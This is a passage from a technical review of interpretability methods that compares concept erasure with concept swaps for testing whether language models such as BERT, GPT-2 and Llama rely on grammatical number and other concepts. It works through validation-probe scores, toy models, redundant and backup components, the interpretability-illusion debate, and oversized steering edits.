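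The gradient-based swaps were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the best swap in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 had the highest scores overall, and the erasers had the lowest reliability in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output, where a linear edit is enough and a more flexible one does unnecessary damage. The last few layers are the most relevant to agreement, since Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number at the gap harmed agreement only after layer 9.

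The evidence for the selectivity scores is weaker than for the completeness scores. About 83% of the sentences have no other noun before the gap, so only some 50,000 test sentences could contribute. The validation probe for the other noun was 88.4% accurate at the final layer, but always guessing "singular" would be right about 81.5% of the time. A score of 0.78 also covers only that noun's grammatical number, so an edit could scramble the tense or the choice of verb without lowering the score.

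### What happened to BERT's answers

Canby and colleagues also fed the edited final-layer states to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before any edit, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep, it almost never did for most of the edit strengths they tried. An edit that merely damaged the hidden state should have left roughly half the answers right. This is strong evidence, independent of any validation probe, that the swap reversed the grammatical number BERT uses to predict the verb.

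They also report that more reliable edits had larger effects on accuracy. The size of the effect is useful for comparing one swap with another, but not a fair way to compare swaps with erasures. A perfect swap should make nearly every answer wrong, lowering accuracy by almost 99 points, while a perfect erasure should leave BERT guessing at random, lowering it by about 49. If BERT always guessed the singular instead, accuracy would fall by only 29 points, because 69.8% of the test subjects are singular. So an eraser could work perfectly and still have less than a third of the effect of a perfect swap.

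### Why did erasure score so low?

AlterRep and INLP share their probes, so the quality of the probes can't explain the gap. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has grammatical number. When a swap changes "plural" to "singular", the new hidden state should resemble that of a real sentence, the one with "boy" in place of "boys". An erased state corresponds to no sentence, so the validation probes weren't trained on anything like it and may classify it badly. Canby and colleagues think the problem is probably with erasing a concept at all, not with INLP or RLACE in particular.

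If they are right, the completeness score is in doubt, because a probe that misreads erased states can't show whether those states still encode number. INLP's score of 0.33 means the validation probe gave one of the two values an average probability of 0.83, but the score doesn't show which one. If the probe gave the higher probability to each sentence's original value, INLP failed to remove number. If it gave the higher probability to "singular" for every sentence, INLP succeeded, because the erased states no longer distinguished singular from plural.

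The toy model shows how a successful erasure can score this badly. With 69.8% singular subjects, the average of $u$ is about −0.79, and erasure sets $u$ to that value in every sentence. Suppose a validation probe computes $2u$ and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid. It then assigns "singular" a probability of 0.83 for every sentence, so the erasure's completeness is 0.34, even though $u$ now contains no information about grammatical number. INLP sets the values along its directions to zero rather than the average, but zero might not lie on the validation probe's decision boundary either.

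Canby and colleagues defend the even split as the right target. When researchers erase a protected attribute such as gender, they train new probes on the erased states, and a new probe can learn to predict each value as often as it occurs. BERT is not retrained on the erased states, so Canby and colleagues don't retrain their validation probes either. They argue that these probes should therefore favour neither value after erasure. The lack of retraining is a good reason to use a fixed probe to estimate what BERT would read from an erased state, but a fixed probe need not give an even split. Its prediction for an unfamiliar state depends on where training happened to put its decision boundary.

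A different target would probably not completely fix INLP's result. A validation probe that predicted the actual frequencies, 69.8% and 30.2%, would give an erasure a completeness of 0.60. INLP's average of 0.83 is further from even than that. Either the erased states still carried some information about number, or they fell in a region where the probe was overconfident. Training a new probe on the edited states would help distinguish these explanations.

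Erasure also has to bring $u$ into a narrower range than a swap does. In the toy model, a swap from plural to singular has a completeness of at least 0.99 whenever it makes $u$ lower than about −2.3, while an erasure reaches 0.99 only if $u$ ends up within 0.01 of zero. A swap that set $u$ to −20 would still count as fully complete under the validation probe, although no real sentence comes anywhere near that value. Making a swap unnaturally strong never lowers completeness, and it lowers selectivity only if it disturbs the one other concept being measured.

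AlterRep's perfect score of 1.00 shows that the edited states were on the right side of the boundary, but not that they looked like ordinary singular or plural states. The most reliable strength was low, at $\alpha = 0.1$. Ravfogel and colleagues used 4, though the two values are comparable only if both teams scaled the probe weights the same way.

The comparison also leaves out LEACE and mean projection, two erasers that did much less unnecessary damage than INLP in the 2025 re-test of amnesic probing. A conclusion about erasure in general would require testing them too. It would also help to include sentences whose number is ambiguous. For example, "The sheep by the gate [MASK] at strangers" allows both "bark" and "barks", so running a validation probe on its hidden state would show how the probe responds when a real sentence favours neither value.

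### A swap that needs no probe

Later work has applied the same scores to models that predict the next token, but for swaps only. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, introduced hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which changes a hidden state without training a probe to guide the edit. To turn "is" into "are", it moves the state in whatever direction most increases the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is". At the final layer, each step is

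$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the weights with which the model scores the two words.

They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using the same agreement corpus as Canby and colleagues. The other methods were AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, so the comparison included no erasure method.

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
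|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

AlterRep's reliability fell from 0.83 in BERT to 0.49 in Pythia, about the same as INLP's in BERT. Evidently, a method isn't reliable just because it swaps a concept's value. AlterRep remained almost perfectly complete in Pythia, but it lost most of its selectivity.

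Khorasani and colleagues also ran the four methods on a benchmark of other grammatical tasks, where HDMI was usually the most reliable or tied for first. Many of the perfect selectivity scores there mean little, because the second concept was the type of preposition in the last 12 tokens and some sentences have no preposition to disturb. For example, all four methods had a selectivity of 1 in both models on the task that tests the gender of the next pronoun, which uses sentences such as "John walked because".

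HDMI's high scores also don't show that a model relies on number. Each step at the final layer raises the new verb's score relative to the old one's by $\alpha\lVert w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$, which is always positive for two different words. A large enough edit would therefore change the verb in any model, including one that had memorised which verb goes with which noun and never represented number. AlterRep's directions come from labels for number, so when editing along them changes the verb, the result is better evidence of what the model uses.

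### Concepts with a real absent value

If erasure struggles with grammatical number because every noun has it, erasure might work better for concepts that can be absent, such as medical symptoms. *LIBERTy* limits its use of LEACE, an erasure method, to these symptoms. The benchmark contains pairs of texts that differ in one concept and anything that depends on it. The difference between a model's predictions for the two texts is the effect that an explanation method should estimate.

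LEACE did poorly even here. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect, and it put the effects of different changes in the right order only 46% of the time. The best method, which finds similar texts that already have the other value, had an average error of 0.36 on the same task and got the order right 75% of the time. However, its averages cover five models, while LEACE ran on only three.

One likely reason is that LEACE doesn't make a symptom absent. Suppose $u = 2$ means that the patient has a headache and $u = -2$ means that they don't. With equal numbers of each, erasure sets $u$ to 0 for every patient. For a patient without a headache, this moves $u$ towards the value for having one. Absence is an ordinary value of the concept, so making the symptom absent means swapping that value in. Whether a concept can be absent therefore helps to decide which swaps make sense, but it doesn't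 provide a natural target for LEACE.

### Deriving a swap from an erasure

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) derives both edits from a single theory. Hidden states for plural sentences follow one distribution, and those for singular sentences follow another. Two invertible functions, $f_{\text{pl}}$ and $f_{\text{sg}}$, map these distributions to the same shared one. To erase number, the researcher applies the function that matches the sentence's number. The two groups then have identical distributions, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. Because the functions are invertible, anyone who knows the erased state and the original number can recover the original state exactly, so only number has been lost.

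A swap from plural to singular erases with one function and then runs the other backwards:

$$h_{\text{swap}} = f_{\text{sg}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{pl}}(h)\big)$$

Applying $f_{\text{sg}}$ to the result gives $f_{\text{pl}}(h)$ again. A hidden state and its swapped version therefore have the same erased state. Saillenfest calls this link between erasing and swapping a duality.

Suppose plural states in the toy model are spread around $u = 2$ and singular states around $u = -2$, in distributions of the same shape. Then $f_{\text{pl}}$ can subtract 2 from $u$ and $f_{\text{sg}}$ can add 2. A plural state of $(2.3, 5)$ becomes $(0.3, 5)$ after this erasure and $(-1.7, 5)$ after the swap. Ordinary erasure would give $(0, 5)$, losing the 0.3 that distinguished this sentence from other plural ones.

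AlterRep changes a hidden state only within the concept subspace, which INLP removes, so INLP turns the original state and its AlterRep version into the same erased state. But INLP also turns many different plural states into that same erased state, so knowing that the sentence was plural isn't enough to recover the original state.

In this theory, the choice of erasure also doesn't determine the swap. If the singular states are symmetric around −2, $f_{\text{sg}}$ could turn $u$ into $-(u+2)$ and still produce the shared distribution. The erasure would be just as thorough, but the swap would send 2.3 to −2.3, which is the mirror edit. Saillenfest chooses functions that mostly shift the hidden states, because earlier research suggests that language models often represent a change of value as a shift.

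The theory assumes that the classifier always identifies a state's value correctly. Real classifiers make mistakes, and in tests on artificial data, the method moved misclassified states in roughly the wrong direction. Even so, it lowered the accuracy of newly trained nonlinear probes to about chance on four sets of text representations. Thorough erasure therefore seems possible for some concepts, regardless of how INLP performed against the validation probes in BERT.

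The swaps had more trouble changing only the intended concept. Saillenfest swapped gender in representations of short biographies and used a second model to turn them back into text. The MUtE swap gave 85% of the gendered words the new gender, compared with 65% and 46% for two simpler swaps. But MUtE scored 33 on BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a correctly rewritten biography, while the simpler swaps scored about 60.

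Saillenfest argues that the simpler methods score well on BLEU because they barely change the text. That can't fully explain MUtE's low score, because a rewrite can change the gender and keep most of the wording. When the second model decoded representations of correctly rewritten biographies, 98% of the gendered words were right and BLEU was 79. In one example, MUtE changed "he" to "she" but also moved a college from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

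The tests cover fairness and text generation, not whether a language model relies on a concept. MUtE's swaps would be more useful than its erasure for testing reliance. The swaps are meant to produce states similar to ordinary ones with the new value, which a model's later layers could process. Erasure moves the states towards a standard bell-shaped distribution that those layers have never received as input. A method can therefore remove a concept thoroughly and still leave a state that is no use for testing the model.

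### Erasing by averaging over swaps

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, avoid both validation probes and unfamiliar concept values. They judge an edit by the words that the language model itself goes on to predict. Their test for a concept subspace has four parts:

- Erasure: the rest of the hidden state contains no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the subspace contains all the information about the concept.
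- Stability: the rest of the hidden state keeps the information about everything else.
- Containment: the subspace contains nothing except the concept.

Correlations make the erasure condition hard to apply directly. In a hypothetical language, "go" is always singular and makes up 70% of the verbs, while "walk" is always plural and makes up the other 30%. Even if an eraser removes exactly the right direction, the choice of verb still reveals the number, so the rest of the hidden state would contain all 0.88 bits of information about number. Reducing this to zero would require erasing the choice of verb as well.

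Their solution is to break the correlation by combining the rest of each hidden state with concept parts that come from other sentences. In the notation used earlier, the model's prediction without knowledge of the concept is the average

$$p_{\text{mixed}}(y\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{h'}\Big[p\big(y \mid (I-P)h+Ph'\big)\Big]$$

where $h'$ is the hidden state of a randomly chosen sentence. Each term in the average is an interchange intervention, so this is an erasure made entirely of swaps. The model never receives a concept part that no sentence could produce, although some of the combinations may still be unusual.

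Averaging the model's predictions over singular and plural values can give a different answer from feeding the model an average state. When 69.8% of subjects are singular, ordinary erasure in the toy model sets $u$ to −0.79 and gives "open" a probability of 0.23. Averaging the predictions gives 0.32.

When Guerner and colleagues applied their measures to English verb number, LEACE removed most of the information about it using a single direction, with relatively little harm to other information. Erasure did much better here than it did with INLP in BERT, though the eraser, the models and the measure all differ. Their concept also has a third value, "not applicable", for words that aren't verbs. This value does represent an absence of number, but swapping it in would steer the model away from producing a verb, which is different from having it produce a verb without information about number.

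They then set the value along that one direction and could control whether the next word was singular or plural in two language models. The direction held a large share of the information about number but not all of it, so a swap can succeed even when the researcher has isolated the concept imperfectly. The same approach did not let them control grammatical gender in French.

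## Why can a swap change the answer when erasure does not?

A swap pushes the model towards a different answer, while erasure only removes some of the support for the original one. If enough support remains elsewhere, the model keeps its original answer after the erasure but changes it after the swap. A swap can also change the answer by creating a signal that the model doesn't normally use, and in that case erasure more accurately shows whether the model relies on the concept.

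Suppose the concept part of the hidden state adds $a$ to the score for the right answer, and everything else adds $r$. If erasure reduces the concept part's contribution to zero and a swap reverses it, the scores are

$$s_{\text{original}} = r + a, \qquad s_{\text{erased}} = r, \qquad s_{\text{swapped}} = r - a$$

Whenever $r$ is positive but smaller than $a$, the swap reverses the answer but the erasure doesn't. To interpret this difference, a researcher has to find out where $r$ comes from and whether the model makes the contribution $a$ in ordinary use.

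### Default answers

A model may favour one answer when it has no information about the concept. Suppose the toy model's score is $s = 1.5u + 1$, so it favours the plural. The table gives the score after each edit, with the probability of "open" in brackets.

| Sentence | No edit | Erasure | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural ($u = 2$) | 4 (0.98) | 1 (0.73) | −2 (0.12) |
| Singular ($u = -2$) | −2 (0.12) | 1 (0.73) | 4 (0.98) |

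A researcher who tests only plural sentences will find that erasure causes no errors and that the swap makes every answer wrong. But erasure makes every answer wrong on singular sentences, so with equal numbers of each, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Even on the plural sentences, erasure lowers the probability of "open" from 0.98 to 0.73.

BERT seems to have had a default of this kind in amnesic probing. When the target word was masked, erasing coarse part of speech hurt performance much less on nouns than on determiners, so a test on nouns alone would have missed most of the damage.

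Code models have a default programming language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such models prefer Python to Rust, C# or PHP in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*. Their score is the total probability of next tokens typical of the other language minus the total for Python, so it runs from −1 to 1, and negative scores favour Python. On prompts that named no language, such as "Write a function that adds two numbers", the average score favoured Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language. The preference was tiny in CodeLlama-7B, at about −0.01 against Rust, but substantial in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at −0.39.

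If erasing the requested language made Qwen act as if the prompt named no language, it would probably still write Python when asked for Python. A test using only Python prompts would then suggest that the model did not need the erased information. Kumar and colleagues did not run this erasure, but their results show why a researcher should also test prompts that request other languages.

### More than one copy

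The model may also hold the concept in several places. Suppose it has two copies of the subject's number, each 2 for plural and −2 for singular, and answers "open" if at least one copy is above 1 (an OR circuit). Erasing a copy sets it to 0.

| Sentence | Edit | Two copies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | None | (2, 2) | open |
| Plural | Erase one copy | (0, 2) | open |
| Plural | Swap one copy to singular | (−2, 2) | open |
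| Plural | Erase both copies | (0, 0) | opens |
| Singular | None | (−2, −2) | opens |
| Singular | Swap one copy to plural | (2, −2) | open |

Erasing one copy of the plural value in a plural sentence doesn't change the answer, but inserting a plural value into a singular sentence does. These edits start from different sentences. When one copy in the plural sentence is swapped to singular, the answer also stays the same. A researcher who suspects a second copy should therefore run both edits on the same sentences, then edit the copies together.

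Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a partly redundant route in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the model to apply a series of moves to a starting state and write down the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They swapped this bit's value in the model's hidden state, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model worked out the next state from the new value. When the moves combined according to the dihedral group $D_8$, it did so 91% of the time.

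They then blocked individual attention edges, the connections through which one token's hidden state receives information from another. They measured the effect as the change in the gap between how often the model followed the new value and how often it followed the old one. Blocking the most important edge reduced this gap by 24%, and blocking four edges together reduced it by 68.7%. Blocking the layer-23 edge alone lowered the gap by 0.069, but blocking it after the other three lowered it by 0.258. When it was blocked alone, the other edges evidently compensated for much of its contribution.

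This kind of redundancy depends on the task as well as the model. Under a second set of rules, the quaternion group $Q_8$, blocking a single edge removed 94% of the effect. The experiment blocked routes rather than erasing a concept, so it shows how a single removal can understate importance but does not directly compare erasure with swapping.

Kumar and colleagues report a case that looks more extreme. They steered 12 components of CodeLlama-7B towards Rust by adding to each the average difference between its activations on Rust and Python prompts. When they left out each component in turn, the model still scored 1.000 every time on a test of whether it used the right language. They conclude that no single component is essential.

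However, they removed components from the set they steered, not from the model. The model also scored 1.000 with no steering, so leaving out part of the steering could hardly have caused an error. Their continuous score is more informative. Steering all 12 components raised the preference for Rust from 0.280 to 0.313, a gain of only 0.033. They stress that each removal changed the score by less than 0.02, but 0.02 is more than half of that gain. Leaving out one component in layer 29 lowered the score to 0.299, a loss of 42% of the gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has redundant copies.

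The result of testing components in groups can depend on how many candidates the search keeps. In a separate search for components whose activations carry the language preference, Kumar and colleagues first kept at most 12 candidates, then 40. The selected components beat random sets of the same size in 1 of 15 settings with the smaller limit and in 6 of 15 with the larger one. In two of those six settings, the selected set contained a single component, so the larger search sometimes helped by finding a better candidate rather than by capturing more copies.

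### Backups that respond to damage

Some copies become important only after an edit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts that John gave the drink to Mary, the same task in which Chen and colleagues later looked for AND and OR gates. Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven groups, one of which, the name movers, copies the right name to the end of the sentence. Another group, the backup name movers, can take over this copying when a researcher knocks out the name movers.

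McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly contributed to the score of the model's top answer, using the weights that turn hidden states into word scores. They then ablated each layer in turn and measured how far that score fell.

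McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, ablating a layer did less harm than removing only its direct contribution. Ablation should do at least as much harm, because later layers may also depend on what the layer computed. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose, while other attention layers barely changed. The later MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lowered the top answer's score, but many of them lowered it less after the ablation. This compensation was only partial on average, but it was enough to make ablation a poor measure of what a layer normally contributes.

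A swap can change the answer when erasure does not if the model has a backup component. Suppose the main component contributes 3 to the right answer, and the backup contributes nothing unless the main component fails, in which case it contributes 2. Erasing the main component's information lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the answer stays the same. Swapping it changes the main component's contribution to −3, so even if the backup contributes its full 2, the total is −1 and the answer reverses.

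Backups can hide the effects of swaps too. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer by copying in its output from 15 other prompts, which is noising rather than erasure. To detect a backup, a researcher can repeat the edit while holding later components at their values from the unedited run. If the answer changes only when those components are held fixed, they were compensating for the edit.

Later research suggests that compensation is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) among the studies that found it in attention layers. It also describes a related process that occurs without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly opposed that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. How strongly a layer opposed the previous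 one depended on how much the previous layer had contributed.

Erasing part of one layer's contribution could therefore also reduce how much the next layer counteracts it, leaving a smaller net change. This process can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2. It would also dampen a swap, so it helps explain why an edit has less effect than expected, but is less useful for explaining why a swap works when erasure doesn't.

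### A copy that the eraser missed

An erasure can leave the concept readable in a form that the eraser doesn't cover. Suppose the toy model's hidden state has two further numbers, $p$ and $q$, each either 1 or −1. They have the same sign when the subject is plural and opposite signs when it is singular. The score is

$$s = 1.5u + pq$$

Both $p$ and $q$ average zero for singular and plural subjects alike, so LEACE changes only $u$.

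| Sentence | No edit | Erase $u$ | Swap $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Singular | −4 | −1 | 2 |

On plural sentences, these scores are the same as those of the model with a default answer, but the two models differ on singular ones. Erasure makes the model with a default answer get every singular sentence wrong, but this model still gets all sentences right, because its remaining score follows the subject's number.

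Jiang's Mamba model, for example, kept its accuracy on parity after a successful linear erasure. In such cases, a nonlinear probe trained on the edited states is a better check.

The surviving copy may also be at another token or appear in a later layer, as part-of-speech information did in BERT. The swap will still change the answer if a later copy supports the original answer less strongly than the swapped value counts against it. Concept scrubbing at every relevant token tests whether the copy prevented erasure from changing the answer.

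### A pathway that the model doesn't normally use

In all the cases so far, the swap correctly identifies information the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can also change the answer through a site that normally has little effect on it. They call this an interpretability illusion.

They illustrate it with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

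$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only $h_3$ passes the input's value to the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected because it changes with the input but does not affect the output. They call $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Let $x$ be 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. The plural state is $(2, 0, 2)$ and the singular state is $(-2, 0, -2)$. Now take the diagonal direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

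$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ 0\right)$$

The plural state has a value of $2/\sqrt2$ along $d$, and the singular state has $-2/\sqrt2$. Copying the singular value into the plural state therefore adds $-4/\sqrt2$ times $d$, which is $(-2, -2, 0)$. The new state is $(0, -2, 2)$, and the output is $2 \times (-2) + 2 = -2$. This is the output for a singular subject, even though $h_3$ still has its plural value.

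| Edit to the plural state | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Swap $h_3$ | (2, 0, −2) | −2 |
| Swap along the diagonal | (0, −2, 2) | −2 |
| Swap all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (−2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Erase $h_1$ | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Erase along the diagonal | (1, −1, 2) | 0 |

The diagonal swap changes the answer because $h_1$ differs between the two sentences and the edit converts part of that difference into a change in $h_2$. Swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full has no effect because $h_2$ is zero in both sentences.

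Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ belong to one component and $h_3$ bypasses it. If a researcher fits mean projection or LEACE to that component, the eraser removes only $h_1$, because $h_2$ never varies, and the output doesn't change. But DAS could find the diagonal, because swapping along it changes the output. The researcher could then wrongly conclude from the swap that the component carries grammatical number to the output, although the erasure correctly indicated that it doesn't. Erasing along the diagonal would also change the output, so the problem comes from the chosen direction and can affect either edit.

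Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The model uses the order of the names to avoid repeating "John". They used DAS to find one direction for name order inside the MLP in layer 8 and another in the hidden state after that layer. They then copied values between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

The table shows how much of the score gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. The last column shows how often the model chose the wrong name.

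| What the patch copied | Gap removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but an output of only 768, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions can't affect the output directly. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the DAS direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Copying the whole MLP even slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the hidden state worked about as well after they removed the part that doesn't affect later layers, although they could only approximate which dimensions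 those were.

Two parts of the MLP could both carry name order and normally cancel each other, leaving the MLP as a whole with no effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because they expect such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist even if the MLP has not learned to use name order.

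### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that hidden states naturally vary in ways that don't affect the output of the next set of weights, so a genuine representation may also have a disconnected part. They see the results as facts about how networks distribute information.

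Wu and colleagues support this with the tiny network. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ is the right direction there, but part of it lies in a space that has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap then keeps only 20% of its effect. In the example above, the output would move from 2 to 1.2 instead of to −2, so the test would reject the correct direction.

However, the 20% comes from the length of the remaining vector, which is about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and a shorter vector reduces the effect by the square of its length, here 0.2. If the researcher rescales the vector to length one, the swap produces the full change to −2. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but for this network it removes the loss.

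The corrected calculation only partly fixes the test, because the diagonal direction also keeps its full effect when the test covers all three numbers. The output depends on only one combination of these numbers, and removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that combination. The test works if it covers only $h_1$ and $h_2$, because removing the disconnected part of the diagonal then leaves $h_2$, and swapping $h_2$ doesn't change the output. This is closer to the GPT-2 experiment, where the test covers the MLP but not the information that bypasses it.

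Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to how the experiment measures success. The MLP direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. They point out that a patch could halve the score gap just by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that cutting the gap by about half still matters when several components contribute to the answer, because three components with that effect could together reverse the answer.

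They also disagree about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model replace one fact with another, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this training may only find a direction that produces one answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the task with names, where the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates.

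In their own GPT-2 runs, Wu and colleagues got an interchange intervention accuracy of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state. Both teams therefore place name order in the hidden state and find little evidence that the MLP carries it. Swapping the whole component is the most useful check on a claim about what the model relies on. If swapping a narrow direction inside the component changes the answer but swapping the whole component doesn't, the researcher needs further evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

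### Edits that are too large

A swap can also change the answer because it is much larger than any change the model would make itself. Suppose the toy model's score is $s = 0.05u + 1$, so grammatical number has almost no influence. A plural sentence scores 1.1. Erasure changes this to 1 and an ordinary swap changes it to 0.9, but setting $u$ to −40 changes it to −1 and reverses the answer. Erasure can't make such an oversized change, because it only moves the concept part to its average.

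Shih and colleagues tested this possibility for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. They had Qwen2.5-7B change verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task and then a new word. In altered prompts, they shuffled the examples' answers, so "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". They built the steering vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. Adding it should make the model perform the task despite the shuffled examples.

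They compared the steering vector's size with that of the typical difference between the hidden states of a correct prompt and its shuffled counterpart. The vector was 77 times as large as the median difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. They then changed the vector's size and compared it with other vectors of the same size. In the table, 0 means no improvement and 1 means the improvement from copying the correct prompt's hidden state at the last token into every layer from the steering layer onwards.

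| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct hidden state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, ordinary size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Ordinary difference, enlarged to the same size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's steering vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Steering at the ordinary size did almost nothing in either model. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one, so the success of steering is weak evidence about that particular task. In Llama, only the right vector had a clear positive effect, so size alone can't explain the result. Even then, the vector didn't recreate the hidden state the model reaches on a correct prompt.

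These results cover one task and one layer in each model. Shih and colleagues chose that layer because steering worked well there. They edited only the last token, and the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt. Later layers could have brought the shuffled information back, much as a second copy can undo an erasure, so the weak effect of an ordinary-sized edit doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the task. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering also needs such large vectors because each layer partly cancels what the previous one added.

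A researcher can check for this problem by reducing a swap to the size of the difference between real inputs. AlterRep needs this check because it can enlarge the values it flips. Interchange interventions avoid this particular problem because they copy their values from real runs.

Shih and colleagues also used a more demanding test of whether the model computes with the new value. In the task with moves, they kept the same swapped bit and changed the next move. The model's next state changed to match, which a fixed push towards one answer would not explain. On the $Q_8$ version, a steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for the swap. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the swap had used, so producing the intended next state did not by itself show that the two edits had changed the same thing.

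## Why can erasure damage the answer when a swap does not?

Erasure can break an answer that survives a swap if the model needs the concept to have some value but responds the same way to every value. The same pattern can appear when the model doesn't use the concept, because the eraser has removed something else or put in a value that disrupts later layers. It can also appear when the swap fails to change the representation the model uses.

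### Strength without sign

Suppose the model has to choose between the verbs "open" and "lock". The number $v$ is 1.5 when "open" fits the sentence and −1.5 when "lock" does, and $u$ is 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. The score for "open" over "lock" is

$$s = \lvert u\rvert\, v$$

A model could work this way if $u$ stayed near zero until the model found a subject. A large value of either sign would then indicate that a subject is present. Zero would mean "absent", which is the condition *LIBERTy* sets for using LEACE.

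For a plural sentence in which "open" fits, the score is 3 and the probability of "open" is 0.95. Erasing $u$ lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5, but swapping its value from 2 to −2 leaves both unchanged. The model's prediction depends on $u$ being far from zero, but not on whether the subject is singular or plural. A researcher who ran only the erasure would probably conclude that the subject's number affects the choice of verb.

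A researcher can tell strength from value by moving $u$ from 2 to −2 in steps. The table compares this model with the original toy model, in which the score for "open" over "opens" is $1.5u$.

| Value of $u$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if only the strength matters | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Score if the value matters | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |

Erasure moves the value only as far as 0, the last point where the two models agree. Interchange interventions can make the same comparison with values from real sentences. If only the strength of the value matters, inserting a weak value of 0.5 from a plural sentence lowers the score to 0.75, while inserting a strong value from a singular sentence leaves it at 3.

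Many real models contain a mild version of this mechanism, because they rescale each hidden state to a standard length before converting it into word scores. A mirror edit doesn't change the length of a hidden state. Removing a component shortens it, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, give the exact factor for the last layer. If $w$ has length one and the edit is $h - t\,(w^\top h)\,w$, the factor is

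$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - t(2-t)\,\kappa^2}}$$

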